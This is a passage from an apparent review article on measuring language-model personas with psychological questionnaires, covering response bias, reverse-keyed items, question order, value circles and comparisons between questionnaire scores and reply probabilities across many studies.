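Subscales were also less distinct in the models' answers than in human answers. Psychologists can check whether two subscales are separate by comparing the correlations between them with the correlations within each. By this measure, 33% of subscale pairs were too close to count as separate in the human answers, compared with an average of 67% in the models' answers. A single general factor also explained 8 to 12 percentage points more of the common variance in the models' answers than in the human ones.

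Simulated respondents also varied their answers across items less than people did. The standard deviation of one respondent's answers averaged 0.79 scale points for the models and 1.19 for people, because the models chose the midpoint more often and the end points less often.

The models' tendency to agree with every item was a smaller problem than the 2023 results suggest. On average, it was 0.24 human standard deviations above the human level, though it ranged from 0.54 below for Claude Sonnet 5 to 1.26 above for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. In all 31 models the researchers checked for this, answers to ordinary and reverse-keyed items correlated negatively, as they should. These models were given personas and different questionnaires, so better models may not fully explain the improvement over 2023.

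Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė combined five comparisons with the human data into one similarity score. The comparisons covered answer frequencies, correlations, reliability, group differences, and the indirect effect of attitudes on performance through engagement. The best language model, MiniMax-M3, scored .814. A Gaussian copula, a statistical formula that reproduces how often people choose each answer and how their answers correlate, scored .824. The researchers had fitted the copula to the 163 employees whose profiles the language models did not receive. The real answers of the 100 employees scored .886.

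The comparison favored the copula, which was fitted to human answers to the same items, while the models received only profiles. A copula also can't simulate answers to new items that no one has answered. The ranking also depends on how the score is weighted. With more weight on the indirect effect and group differences, the best model scored higher than the copula, .80 to .70. Still, a copula can match a model on this score without representing engagement or performance, so a high score is poor evidence that the model represents those constructs.

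Asking all the items in one call may have produced some of the coherence. When the researchers tested five models with a separate call for each of the 12 subscales, subscale scores moved by up to 1.26 standard deviations for Llama 4 Maverick. They calculated the factor results only for answers given in one call, so they cannot say how much of the structure comes from the model reading its own earlier answers.

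### Items that work differently for models and people

Song and Hong (2026), in *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, removed that source of coherence by sending each item separately. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered 14 items on digital skills as 1,300 Korean personas. The researchers had estimated each item's difficulty and the thresholds between answer categories from 6,245 Korean adults, and they held these values fixed to check how well the model's answers fitted them.

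Alpha for the model's answers was about .94 on both the computer and the smartphone items, close to the human figures of .965 and .938. Because the calls were separate, this consistency must come from the personas. But on the computer items, people chose the lowest of the four categories in 21.5% of answers, while the model chose it in 0.18%.

Song and Hong also used infit, which compares the scatter of answers around their expected values with the scatter that the Rasch model predicts. It should be near 1. For 12 of the 14 items it was between .45 and .68, so the language model's answers were more predictable than the human calibration implies. The other two items, both about scanning for malware, had values of 1.46 and 1.78. Relative to the other items, the language model treated malware scanning as 1.8 logits harder than people did, which is DIF that alpha did not detect.

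Three preregistered changes did little to restore the model's use of the lowest category. Removing an instruction to avoid stereotypes left its use at 0.2–0.3%, reversing the order of the categories gave 0.3–0.4%, and adding facts about each persona's access to technology raised it to about 1.3%. For the 25 personas now described as not having used the internet in the past month, the model chose the lowest category on 17% of the computer items and the second-lowest on 75%. People who reported not having used the internet in the past month chose the lowest on 78%.

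The model therefore had the relevant fact but still gave a milder answer. Subtracting one persona condition from another does not remove a tendency like this, because it affects only answers near the bottom of the scale. If a model playing the cautious officer avoids "not like me at all", its stimulation score will fall less than it should, while the rise in its security score will be unaffected.

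In *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini and Claude answered the CES-D, a depression questionnaire, as demographically different personas. An item response model with a separate set of thresholds for each item showed differential item functioning by gender, but the pattern differed from that in human data, so a test developer could not have used these personas to find the items that are biased among people.

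The student personas in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* were no more useful as a respondent pool. When the pool consisted of one model under four prompt conditions, how well an item separated the simulated respondents was almost uncorrelated with how well it separated human students (average ρ = −.006). The correlation rose to .211 when the pool took one prompt condition from each of the 42 models, so the differences between models were slightly human-like, unlike those between prompts for a single model.

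### Which persona prompts reproduce Schwartz's circle

For values, the usual test is whether the answers reproduce Schwartz's circle. Rozen and colleagues ran the 57-item PVQ 300 times for each model and kind of persona prompt. They calculated the correlations among the 19 narrower values into which Schwartz later divided his original ten. They then used multidimensional scaling to draw a map that places strongly correlated values close together. They rotated and aligned this map with one from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, and measured the remaining distance between the two.

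The table shows this misfit for four of the six models at a temperature of 0.7, which makes their answers moderately random. Lower values mean a better fit.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | .88 | .69 | .44 | .64 |
| Title and surname | .28 | .57 | .44 | .19 |
| Age, gender, occupation, hobby | .74 | .75 | .22 | .15 |
| Short sketch written by the model | .22 | .28 | .40 | .25 |
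| Value anchor | .22 | .11 | .10 | .17 |

Value anchors gave the most dependable results, with a misfit between .10 and .23 across all six models and both temperature settings. The other prompts were erratic. For example, demographic facts worked slightly better than anchors for Gemma 2 27B but worse than no persona for Gemini Pro. The average ranking of the values was much easier to reproduce. It correlated above .8 with the human ranking for many combinations of model and prompt, including some whose maps were poor.

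The success of anchoring has a simple explanation. In the data from Rozen and colleagues, the fall in scores from the anchored value to the opposing ones roughly follows a sine curve. If a value at angle $\theta_j$ scores $a\cos(\theta_j - \phi)$ when the anchor is at angle $\phi$, and the anchors are spread evenly around the circle, the correlation between two values across all the runs is

$$r_{jk} = \cos(\theta_j - \theta_k)$$

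Because the researchers used anchors from all round the circle and the model has learned which values go together, neighbouring values correlate near 1, values a quarter of the circle apart at 0, and opposites at −1. These correlations form a perfect circle. Demographic prompts vary values less evenly, so they are a harder test of the model's associations, and models often failed it.

A model could learn which values go together from the wording alone. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) applies the same mapping technique to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The embeddings of the 57 items recovered Schwartz's value dimensions about as well as human ratings did, without anyone answering the questionnaire. A human-like circle could therefore still come from surface compliance.

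Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) repeated the exercise in *Teaching Values to Machines*, using the 40-item PVQ and seven models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B. Their prompts quoted Schwartz's own definitions. The prompt for power, for example, describes a person who values "social status and prestige". All seven models produced the circle, with similarity to the human map between 71% and 88%. The best match came from combining these runs with runs that had no value prompt, which were included to represent the 53% of people who have no single dominant value. Because the prompts state the values outright, producing the circle this way is even weaker evidence of traits than producing it with anchors.

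The circle also cannot show the item artifacts that matter most for a value shift. Correlations don't depend on item averages, so adding a full point to one item in every run would leave the map unchanged. If the point were added only under the one anchor whose wording the item resembles, the map would change slightly but still look like a circle.

### Comparing persona conditions within one model

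Only two of these studies, the comparison of simulated men and women and the analysis of the depression scale, test whether items work differently across personas given to the same model. Both vary the persona's gender, and neither uses a value questionnaire.

Several other studies come close. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed one field of a profile and had the same simulated employee answer the questions again. Switching between a managerial and a non-managerial role moved subscale scores by 0.49 human standard deviations on average, about the size of the real difference between managers and other staff (0.46). Switching education moved them by 0.33 and switching gender by 0.06. The researchers report these well-controlled shifts only for subscales, so a few items could be responsible. They also tried a CFI-based invariance check against the human data but dropped it from their scoring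 because the factor models did not converge reliably.

Plisiecki and colleagues also compared neutral instructions with a very general persona prompt, which asked models to answer as a prototypical human. Under neutral instructions, the main dimension of difference among the 50 models explained 47.1% of the variation in their questionnaire scores. This dimension partly reflected how readily a model attributes inner experience to itself. With the human persona, the models' answers to items about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy became more alike. Across 1,292 items, those whose answers converged most also tended to lose more of their loading on the questionnaire's main factor, though the relationship was weak (ρ = −.215).

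This suggests one way metric invariance could fail. Without a persona, an item about vivid daydreams may partly measure whether a model will claim to daydream at all. A human persona removes that influence, so the item then measures something different. Items about what someone considers important could have the same problem, which would make the condition without a persona a poor baseline for value shifts. Comparing two human personas would avoid this problem.

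Some studies compare answers to the same item across conditions without matching respondents on the latent variable. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) pairs each model's answers to each item in Chinese and English and tests the difference, but states that this is not conventional DIF.

The data from Rozen and colleagues cannot fill the gap either. Their 300 runs, spread evenly over 19 anchors, would give about 16 runs per anchor, which is far too few to estimate the loadings of 57 items. The runs within an anchor are also little more than repeated samples of the same prompt.

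## Experiments that change item wording, direction and order

A researcher can look for item artifacts without fitting a factor model by keeping the language model and persona prompt fixed, changing a feature of the questionnaire that should not matter, and checking whether the score changes. The respondent is the same in both versions, so the latent value should be the same too. The comparison therefore needs no anchor items, unlike a test for DIF.

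If the score changes when items are reworded, reversed or reordered, it depended partly on the original version of the questionnaire. If the score stays the same, the persona may have caused a trait-like change or only surface compliance, since a model that can identify an item about security can usually identify its paraphrase too. The results are also harder to interpret for a language model than for a person because, as Schwager and colleagues point out, the persona and the item are parts of one prompt, and the model predicts its answer from all of it.

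### Item direction and response bias

The largest test of item direction used models with no persona. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. Each model received every item in a new conversation, with random sampling switched off. About half the items for each trait were reverse-keyed. For example, agreeing with "I worry about things" raises the neuroticism score, while agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers it.

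Their equation for the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ is

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the trait and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The key $k_j$ is +1 for an ordinary (forward-keyed) item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias $b_i$ is a tendency towards one end of the scale whatever the item says. Averaging over many items removes most of the noise and leaves

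$$\bar{R}_{\text{forward}} = \theta_i + b_i \qquad\qquad \bar{R}_{\text{reverse}} = 2m - \theta_i + b_i$$

On a five-point scale, a worrier with a trait level of 4 and no bias averages 4 on the forward items and 2 on the reverse ones. A respondent with a trait level of 3 and a bias of +1 averages 4 on both. The two would get the same score on a questionnaire with only forward items.

The same equations show what makes respondents differ from one another. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance between the two averages is

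$$\text{Cov}(\bar{R}_{\text{forward}}, \bar{R}_{\text{reverse}}) = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$$

When respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who agree more with the forward items agree less with the reverse ones, so the correlation between the two averages is negative. When they differ mainly in bias, both averages rise together and the correlation is positive. If $\rho$ is that correlation, bias accounts for a share $(1+\rho)/2$ of the variation.

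For neuroticism, the correlation $\rho$ was −.82 among people and +.68 among models, which gives bias shares of 9% and 84%. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 9–16% of the variation between people and 81–90% of the variation between models. Five models gave the same answer to all 300 items, but the correlations among models stayed positive without them.

The figures of 81–90% describe differences between models, not how much of any one answer bias determines. Companies train their models towards similar characters, and if the models hardly differ in a trait, even a modest bias will account for most of the variation between them. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, had about as much bias as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as much on openness and extraversion. Among the open models, which had 1 to 70 billion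 parameters, bias fell only slightly with size, and the trend was not significant for any trait.

Some models were biased towards agreement and others towards disagreement, so a general habit of agreeing cannot explain the bias. A preference for attractive answers cannot explain it either, because this method treats that preference as part of the trait.

### Why reliability fell as reverse-keyed items increased

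Meyer and colleagues then added 24 measures of risk attitudes, including tasks in which the model chooses between lotteries. A lottery task can also contain reverse-keyed items, if the risky option is labeled A in some problems and B in others. Across all 29 measures, models answered less consistently when a larger share of the items was reverse-keyed (r = −.95, compared with −.41 for humans).

On measures with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between two items was .61 and alpha ranged from .85 to .96. Most psychologists would accept these values as good evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced measures, the average correlation was near zero, and alpha fell to −.52 on one task.

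In the equation, after the researcher reverses the scores of the reverse-keyed items, two items keyed the same way have a covariance of $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$, and two items keyed in opposite ways have a covariance of $\sigma_\theta^2 - \sigma_b^2$. Bias therefore makes a forward-only scale look consistent but largely cancels out in a balanced scale. If the models barely differ in the trait, the average covariance between items in a balanced scale is close to zero. Alpha can even become negative, because a balanced scale has slightly more pairs keyed in opposite ways than pairs keyed the same way.

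Meyer and colleagues tried ten ways of presenting the questions, and the pattern held under all of them, with correlations from −.83 to −.95. When they dropped the reverse-keyed personality items that contained a negation, the forward–reverse correlations hardly changed, so difficulty with negation is an unlikely cause too.

The PVQ has no reverse-keyed items, so a high alpha for a model's PVQ answers is weak evidence that they reflect a value. Centring removes a bias that affects every item equally, but it does not help if the model is more biased towards agreement on some items than on others, or if answers have reached the end of the scale.

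### Splitting a persona shift into trait and bias

Meyer and colleagues did not test persona prompts, and they measured personality and risk rather than values. Their method extends easily to a persona shift, however. With $\Delta$ for the change from no persona to persona,

$$\Delta\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta\bar{R}_{\text{forward}} - \Delta\bar{R}_{\text{reverse}}) \qquad\qquad \Delta b = \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta\bar{R}_{\text{forward}} + \Delta\bar{R}_{\text{reverse}})$$

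Suppose a researcher writes reverse-keyed security items to go with the PVQ portraits, and the officer prompt has these effects on the six-point scale.

| Items | No persona | Officer persona | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-keyed security items | 4.0 | 5.2 | +1.2 |
| Reverse-keyed security items | 3.0 | 2.6 | −0.4 |

The trait part of the shift is ½(1.2 + 0.4) = 0.8, and the bias part is ½(1.2 − 0.4) = 0.4. A researcher with only the forward items would report an uncentred shift of 1.2, a third of which comes from a greater readiness to agree.

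The split assumes that forward and reverse items respond equally strongly to the value and that neither is limited by the ends of the scale. If the forward items had started at 5.6, they could have risen by only 0.4. If the reverse items then fell by 1.2, the formula would give a bias of −0.4 that comes entirely from the scale's upper limit. Reverse-keyed items also cannot rule out that the 0.8 is surface compliance.

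Differences between personas may reflect less bias than differences between default models. In the study of simulated Lithuanian employees, answers to ordinary and reverse-keyed items correlated negatively in all 31 models that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė checked. By the formula above, a negative correlation across personas means the personas differ more in the trait than in bias. This is plausible because personas give a model reasons to answer differently, which default models lack. But those questionnaires measured attitudes to work, and nobody seems to have published the same check for Schwartz's values.

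Good reverse-keyed value items are hard to write because few people would call themselves indifferent to safety, for example. Meyer and colleagues suggest an easier method, reversing the order of the answer options for half the items, but they have not tested it. This could reveal a preference for a particular label or position without changing the wording of the PVQ. Reversing the options for every item did not solve the problem in their experiments.

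### Question order

The order of the questions often affects models' answers, though it shouldn't. For *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (PERSIST), Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave 25 open models questionnaires about the Big Five and about darker traits such as narcissism. They asked the questions one at a time in a continuing conversation, in 250 different random orders. With random sampling switched off, nearly all the variation between runs must come from the order.

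Larger models' answers varied less, but even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Answers to questionnaires adapted for language models were just as unstable, so items written for humans, such as those about getting depressed, are not the only cause. Asking models to reason before answering generally increased the variation.

Personas changed both the scores and their stability. An antisocial persona and one with schizophrenia lowered scores on desirable traits and raised scores on undesirable ones, as expected from their descriptions. Across item orders, answers varied less for a Buddhist monk persona than for the default assistant, and more for the persona with schizophrenia. A researcher who runs each condition once is therefore comparing measurements with different amounts of noise.

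Whether 0.3 points matters depends on the size of the shift. If two security items each vary by 0.3 independently, their average varies by about 0.21, and the difference between one run with the officer persona and one without it varies by 0.3. The officer's 1.8-point shift from the earlier example is much larger than that, but a shift of 0.3 could be due to item order alone. Using 25 random orders in each condition reduces the uncertainty in the difference to about 0.06, though it does not remove any bias that appears in every order.

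Item order affects more than total scores. *The Dual Nature of LLM Persona* (Yuan, 2026) gave GPT-4o American and Chinese-American personas and a 50-item Big Five questionnaire. The study compared the five total scores with the pattern of correlations among the answers within each run. The study's percentages appear to describe how well each of these identified the persona.

The total scores lost 21% when the questions were randomised, but Yuan still considers them fairly robust. The correlation patterns lost 42% when the orders did not match. When the runs shared an order, the correlation patterns recovered to 84%, compared with 76% for the total scores. Yuan concludes that the pattern depends on the frame in which the questions appear and is not intrinsic to the persona.

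This complicates invariance testing, because researchers estimate loadings from correlations between items. If the officer persona answers the items in one order and the model without a persona answers them in another, metric invariance could fail even though the persona has not changed how the items work. Using the same order in both conditions avoids this, but the loadings may then hold only for that order. Repeating the test with several shared orders would show whether the loadings hold more generally. Yuan's results are less of a problem for value shifts, which depend on averages rather than correlations. The results come from one model, two closely related personas and a personality questionnaire.

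### Wording, answer labels and instructions

Paraphrasing tests whether a shift depends on particular words. Tosato and colleagues wrote 100 versions of each question with the help of another language model, and two of the researchers checked them. Paraphrasing increased the variation in answers beyond what reordering produced in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but made no significant difference in the 19 smaller models. The larger models may respond to small differences in meaning that the researchers overlooked, in which case some of the extra variation is reasonable.

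Schwager and colleagues found that in most of the 13 small models they tested, rewriting the task instruction or changing the answer symbols (for example, from 1–5 to A–E) changed the answers more than paraphrasing the item or the persona did. On the Big Five questionnaire, two prompts with the same meaning produced answer distributions that differed by 0.5 to 1.05 scale points on average, depending on the model. The persona's influence grew with model size but remained weak on some items.

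Part of that result may reflect weak personas. The descriptions came from a general collection and may have included little about traits such as neuroticism, so the persona would have little influence even if the model followed it well. A prompt that states "safety matters a great deal to you" should have a larger effect relative to a change of answer symbols. Small effects also need careful interpretation, because some of the smallest models hardly reacted to certain changes, which Schwager and colleagues attribute to a failure to process that part of the prompt. They suggest averaging each persona's answers over all the prompt versions so that no single version determines the estimate.

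Value questions have the same weakness. In *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) varied the prompt style, option order and option labels for questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. They obtained answers from the probability of the option's label, the probability of the whole answer, and the text that the model generated. Results varied widely with all three methods. Adding a persona from a particular country had little effect on the generated text. The apparent size of a value shift may therefore depend on how the researcher obtains the answer as well as on the item.

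*Persona Non Grata* (2026) reports similar instability in multiple-choice tests of ability, across 41 personas, 48 prompt settings and four open models.

Careless rewording can also introduce bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises an earlier experiment on agreement for turning its questions into yes-or-no form by adding phrases such as "wouldn't you agree", because such negative phrasing affects human answers too.

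### Items that keep the same answer under hundreds of personas

Another problem, besides instability, is that some answers hardly change when the persona does. In *Inertia in Moral and Value Judgments of Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and Cho (2024) kept the items the same and varied the personas. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, the 57-item PVQ and a 30-item questionnaire on moral judgments. They used 200 personas for each questionnaire, with randomly chosen ages, incomes, religions, occupations and countries.

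On average, about 60% of the responses fell on one answer option, and in some cases more than 95% did. Over 90% of responses from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet were "strongly agree" for the statement that hurting a defenceless animal is one of the worst things a person can do. Three separate sets of 200 personas produced nearly identical results, with average correlations of about .99.

Lee and colleagues call this resistance inertia. For the answers on one moral dimension, they define it as

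$$I = 1 - \frac{H}{\log_2 6}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the answers, a measure of how evenly they spread over the six options. Inertia is 1 if every persona gives the same answer and 0 if the answers spread evenly. They also measured steerability, the distance between the distributions of answers with and without personas.

| Moral dimension | Inertia | Steerability | Answers in the two most common options |
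|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | .50 | .29 | 91% |
| Avoiding harm | .46 | .29 | 89% |
| Loyalty to one's group | .20 | .47 | 68% |
| Respect for authority | .19 | .48 | 66% |
| Purity | .17 | .43 | 62% |

A general preference for one answer option cannot explain these differences, because it would affect all five dimensions alike. Lee and colleagues suspect the cause is safety training, which rewards models for rejecting harm and unfairness. But the persona traits may also have little bearing on the answers. Most people oppose cruelty to animals whatever their income or religion, and without a human comparison it is hard to tell how much the models' answers should have varied.

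A persona's religion implies something about its view of tradition, and tradition scores varied with religion. In an analysis of three models, average tradition scores on the PVQ ranged from 2.48 for personas without a religion to 4.32 for Orthodox ones, an effect of 1.42 standard deviations. Religion had a much smaller effect on universalism (0.32 standard deviations), and the persona's sex had almost none on any value. The models thus changed their answers selectively, as someone with a value would, but Lee and colleagues caution that the effect may still be a stereotype of Orthodox believers.

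Their check on question order is less reassuring than they suggest. They shuffled the moral questionnaire for 60 personas and reported a correlation of .77 with the original results. But the centred score for avoiding harm fell from +0.60 to +0.14, respect for authority rose from −0.54 to −0.08, and fairness changed sign, from −0.29 to +0.04. The five averages they print correlate at only .49, so the .77 may come from a more detailed comparison. They left the answer options in place, so the check also cannot rule out a preference for a particular option.

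### Answering as a person or predicting a person's answer

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) gave models the same questions under two different tasks. They put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models in 13 combinations of language and country. In the role-play version, the model answered as if it were a person from Egypt, for example. In the prediction version, it predicted how such a person would answer.

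The table compares both versions with the model's answer to the plain English question. Distances range from 0 to 1, and a positive gain means the answer moved closer to the real answers from that country.

| Model | Shift, role-play | Shift, prediction | Gain, role-play | Gain, prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | .193 | .261 | .031 | .073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .192 | .209 | .019 | .019 |
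| Gemini 2.5 Flash | .216 | .238 | .059 | .075 |
| Qwen3-235B | .216 | .255 | .020 | .034 |

Every model moved further when it predicted, and three of the four also came closer to the human answers. For GPT-5.4, the shift was 35% larger and the gain in closeness was more than twice as large. The gains were mostly on topics such as religion, gender roles and work, while questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult. All the gains were small compared with the original distance from the human answers, which was .31 to .37. That distance could never reach zero because Wedgwood and colleagues compared a single answer from the model with the whole spread of human opinion.

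If role-play only meant giving the answer that the description implies, both versions should produce the same answer. The difference suggests that the model's default answers limit how far its answers shift during role-play, much as in the experiments on inertia. The answers may also differ because the model can play an unusual Egyptian in role-play, whereas a prediction should be the most likely answer. Either way, asking for a prediction is a useful control because it shows what the model associates with a persona, and a researcher can then see how much of that association appears in the role-play answers.

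### Personas tested on the questionnaire that produced them

Changing the items matters most when the persona came from a questionnaire. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues started with 826 sets of simulated answers to a 24-item personality questionnaire, the EPQR-A. Five models turned each set into a description of a person, then answered the same questionnaire in the role of the people they had described.

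GPT-4o's personas scored almost the same as the original answers, averaging 2.16 out of 6 on extraversion, against 2.26, and 3.06 on neuroticism, against 3.08. But the persona descriptions closely paraphrased some of the questions. One item asks "Do you tend to keep in the background on social occasions?", and one description states that Alex "rarely stays in the background during social occasions". The model only has to find that sentence to answer the item. The test is circular because the same items are used both to create the persona and to test whether it works.

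Amidei and colleagues also gave the personas a different questionnaire, the 44-item Big Five Inventory. Extraversion scores on the two questionnaires correlated at .94 to .99, and neuroticism scores at .70 to .93. They interpret this as a sign that the models had absorbed the traits more deeply. The correlations do show that the scores are consistent across the two questionnaires, but the questionnaires overlap heavily. For instance, both include items about being talkative and about worrying.

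Psychoticism was a harder test, since the EPQR-A measures it and the Big Five Inventory does not. Amidei and colleagues expected personas with high psychoticism to score low on agreeableness, but the correlations were close to zero for four models and +.44 for the fifth. This failed prediction is weak evidence because the psychoticism scale is unreliable even among people. Still, scores on the two questionnaires agreed best where the questions were nearly the same.

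Results can be circular even when the test questions differ from the items used to build the persona. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès built personas partly from people's answers to 21 value items, then asked questions on other topics. The value closest in meaning to the question often dominated the answer. For the question of whether the government should reduce income differences, belief in equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers, compared with 14% in the answers of the people themselves, for whom country mattered most. When the researchers withheld the most influential attribute from the persona, the next most influential one became dominant for 13 of the 15 questions.

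The simplest case of this problem is a persona that states "safety matters a great deal to you" and is then tested with a security item. A better design builds the persona from one set of constructs and tests it on another, as Hsu and colleagues did with their seven scales. For values, a researcher could describe the officer's work and habits without mentioning safety, remove any sentence that resembles an item, and then measure security with items written after the persona was finished.

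## Value questionnaires compared with replies to everyday requests

A questionnaire alone can't show whether a value shift carries over to everyday requests, even if the persona prompt never mentions safety and the items were written afterwards. That requires checking how the same model replies to users who want help. Song and colleagues made the most direct comparison of this kind, using the same models and persona prompts for both measures.

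The study has two versions. In the first, *Established Psychometric vs. Ecologically Valid Questionnaires*, Choi, Song and colleagues (September 2025) asked ten models to rate ready-made replies on the six-point PVQ scale. This is still a kind of questionnaire, although its items look like ordinary conversations. The 2026 version, retitled *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, instead calculates how likely a model is to write each reply. Without personas, the models' ranking of the ten values on the 40-item PVQ (PVQ-40) correlated at .61 on average with the ranking from ratings, but at only .31 with the ranking from probabilities. The two versions used mostly different models, so the method may not explain the whole gap. The results below come from the 2026 version.

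### How the replies were matched to values

The replies come from a dataset in *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025), built from 104 real requests. Some are messages people sent to chatbots, and others are personal problems from Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby. GPT-4o wrote five replies to each. In one request, someone asks what to do if their fiancé's seriously ill father dies close to the wedding. One reply advises cancelling the wedding for now out of respect for the family.

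Han and colleagues had about 46 people rate how similar each reply was to their own thoughts, rather than judge which value it expressed. The same people also filled in the 21-item PVQ. A reply counts as a conformity reply if its similarity ratings have a correlation of at least .30 with the raters' conformity scores, as is the case for the reply about cancelling the wedding.

This is slower than labelling by eye, but a text that seems to express a value often does not appeal to the people who hold it. Han and colleagues ran the same check on samples from two existing datasets, and only 5% and 10% of the texts matched their original labels. When they asked GPT-4o to write replies for a particular value, 11% succeeded.

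A substantial minority of the 286 matches that Song and colleagues use may be accidental, though. There are 5,200 pairs of a reply and a value, with 46 raters each. If no reply were related to any value, about 110 correlations would still exceed .30 by chance.

### From probabilities to a value score

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The researchers give the model a request $s$ and work through a fixed reply $r$ one token at a time, adding up the logarithms:

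$$\log P(r \mid s) = \sum_t \log P(w_t \mid s, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

The score for a value $v$ is the average over the replies matched to it, taken first within each request and then across requests:

$$\text{score}(v) = \frac{1}{|S_v|}\sum_{s \in S_v}\frac{1}{|R_{v,s}|}\sum_{r \in R_{v,s}} \log P(r \mid s)$$

Here $S_v$ is the set of requests with at least one reply matched to $v$, and $R_{v,s}$ is the set of such replies to request $s$. The requests contain no rating scale and don't mention values, so they give the model far fewer cues to recognise.

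The sum of the log probabilities depends heavily on length. A reply of 40 tokens, each with a probability of .02, scores 40 × ln .02 = −156. A reply of 60 such tokens scores −235, only because it is longer.

Without a persona, the eight models tested gave similar answers to PVQ-40 items that measure the same value. The value an item measures explained 52.6% of the variation in item scores, compared with the 23% expected if the value labels were shuffled. For the probabilities of replies to everyday requests, value explained about 4% of the variation, the same as expected with shuffled labels.

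Song and colleagues checked whether the dataset was too noisy to show any pattern. They matched replies to values using half of the human raters, then looked at how the other half had rated the same replies. Value explained 8.4% of the variation in those ratings, compared with the 2.3% expected if there were no structure, so the matches do carry information. With the same matches, value explained 2.2% of the variation in the models' probabilities. For personality traits, the human ratings showed no significant structure, so the dataset is a fair test only for values.

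The 52.6% should be read against the check's result for people, who produce only 8.4% on this material. A person's own PVQ profile also predicted their ratings of new replies only very weakly (partial correlation .06). Reply scores will probably look less tidy than questionnaire scores, in both people and models.

### Rewriting the questionnaires to hide what they measure

If models answer consistently because they recognise the value in each item, hiding the cues to that value should make them less consistent. In a study without personas, Song and colleagues rewrote all 40 PVQ items and all 44 items of a Big Five questionnaire as descriptions of conduct. For example, "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say.

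| | PVQ-40 (values) | Big Five (personality) |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained by construct, original items | .526 | .492 |
| Variation explained by construct, rewritten items | .432 | .241 |
| Expected by chance | .23 | .09 |
| Models showing a fall | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| p-value | .078 | .004 |
| Recognition score, original items | .70 | .85 |
| Recognition score, rewritten items | .63 | .68 |

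The recognition score shows how well the models could tell which construct an item measures, with 1 as perfect. With the chance level subtracted, rewriting the items removed about 63% of the structure for personality and about a third for values. The evidence for values is weaker, but the treatment was also weaker, because the models recognised the rewritten PVQ items almost as well as the originals. Value items are hard to disguise; the rewritten security item, for example, is still recognisable because it describes following news of border incidents and wanting more spending on the police.

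The rewriting also brought the questionnaires closer to the reply probabilities, raising the average rank correlation from .31 to .42 for values and from .26 to .46 for personality. This would be expected if recognisable wording had been distorting the questionnaire scores. But specific behaviour is narrower than a general statement, and someone who labels every jar in the kitchen may still take shortcuts through unfamiliar streets. Nobody gave the rewritten items to people, so human answers might also lose some consistency.

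Four pairs of models were also compared before and after training to follow instructions. The training raised the share explained by value from .417 to .613 on the original PVQ items, but the share barely changed on the rewritten items (.453 and .447). Training also changed the reply probabilities in much the same way in all four pairs, but the values that rose in the replies were not those that rose on the questionnaire.

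### Eight demographic personas

For the persona experiment, Song and colleagues used seven open-weight models, whose token probabilities anyone can read. They gave each model eight one-line personas: male, female, aged 20 to 39, aged over 80, left-wing, right-wing, university-educated, and educated below university level. After centring each value profile, as described at the start, they subtracted the model's profile without a persona. They compared the resulting shifts with differences among 37,398 respondents to the European Social Survey, for example between people over 80 and the whole sample.

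The cosine between the two lists of ten shifts measures their agreement. It is +1 when the model's values shift in the same proportions as the human group's, −1 when every shift is reversed, and 0 when there is no relation. The overall size of the shifts does not affect it.

| Persona | PVQ-40 | PVQ-21 | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | +.68 | +.42 | −.59 |
| Female | +.06 | +.13 | +.62 |
| Aged 20–39 | +.95 | +.60 | −.26 |
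| Over 80 | +.89 | +.82 | +.05 |
| Right-wing | +.70 | +.69 | −.69 |
| Left-wing | +.86 | +.78 | +.65 |
| Below university | +.53 | +.71 | −.40 |
| University | +.10 | −.42 | +.35 |
| Average | +.60 | +.47 | −.03 |

The model's shift had the same sign as the human difference in 62 of 80 cases (eight personas times ten values) on PVQ-40 and in 40 of 80 for the replies. No single model caused this result. All seven models had positive cosines on PVQ-40, but for the replies four of the seven cosines were negative and the highest was +.20.

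The questionnaire shifts were also too large. On PVQ-40, they averaged 0.67 relative to the spread between values in the starting profile, compared with 0.20 for the human groups and 0.37 for the replies. When prompted to answer as an 80-year-old, the models shifted their answers in the right direction but too far.

### Opposite personas moved the replies the same way

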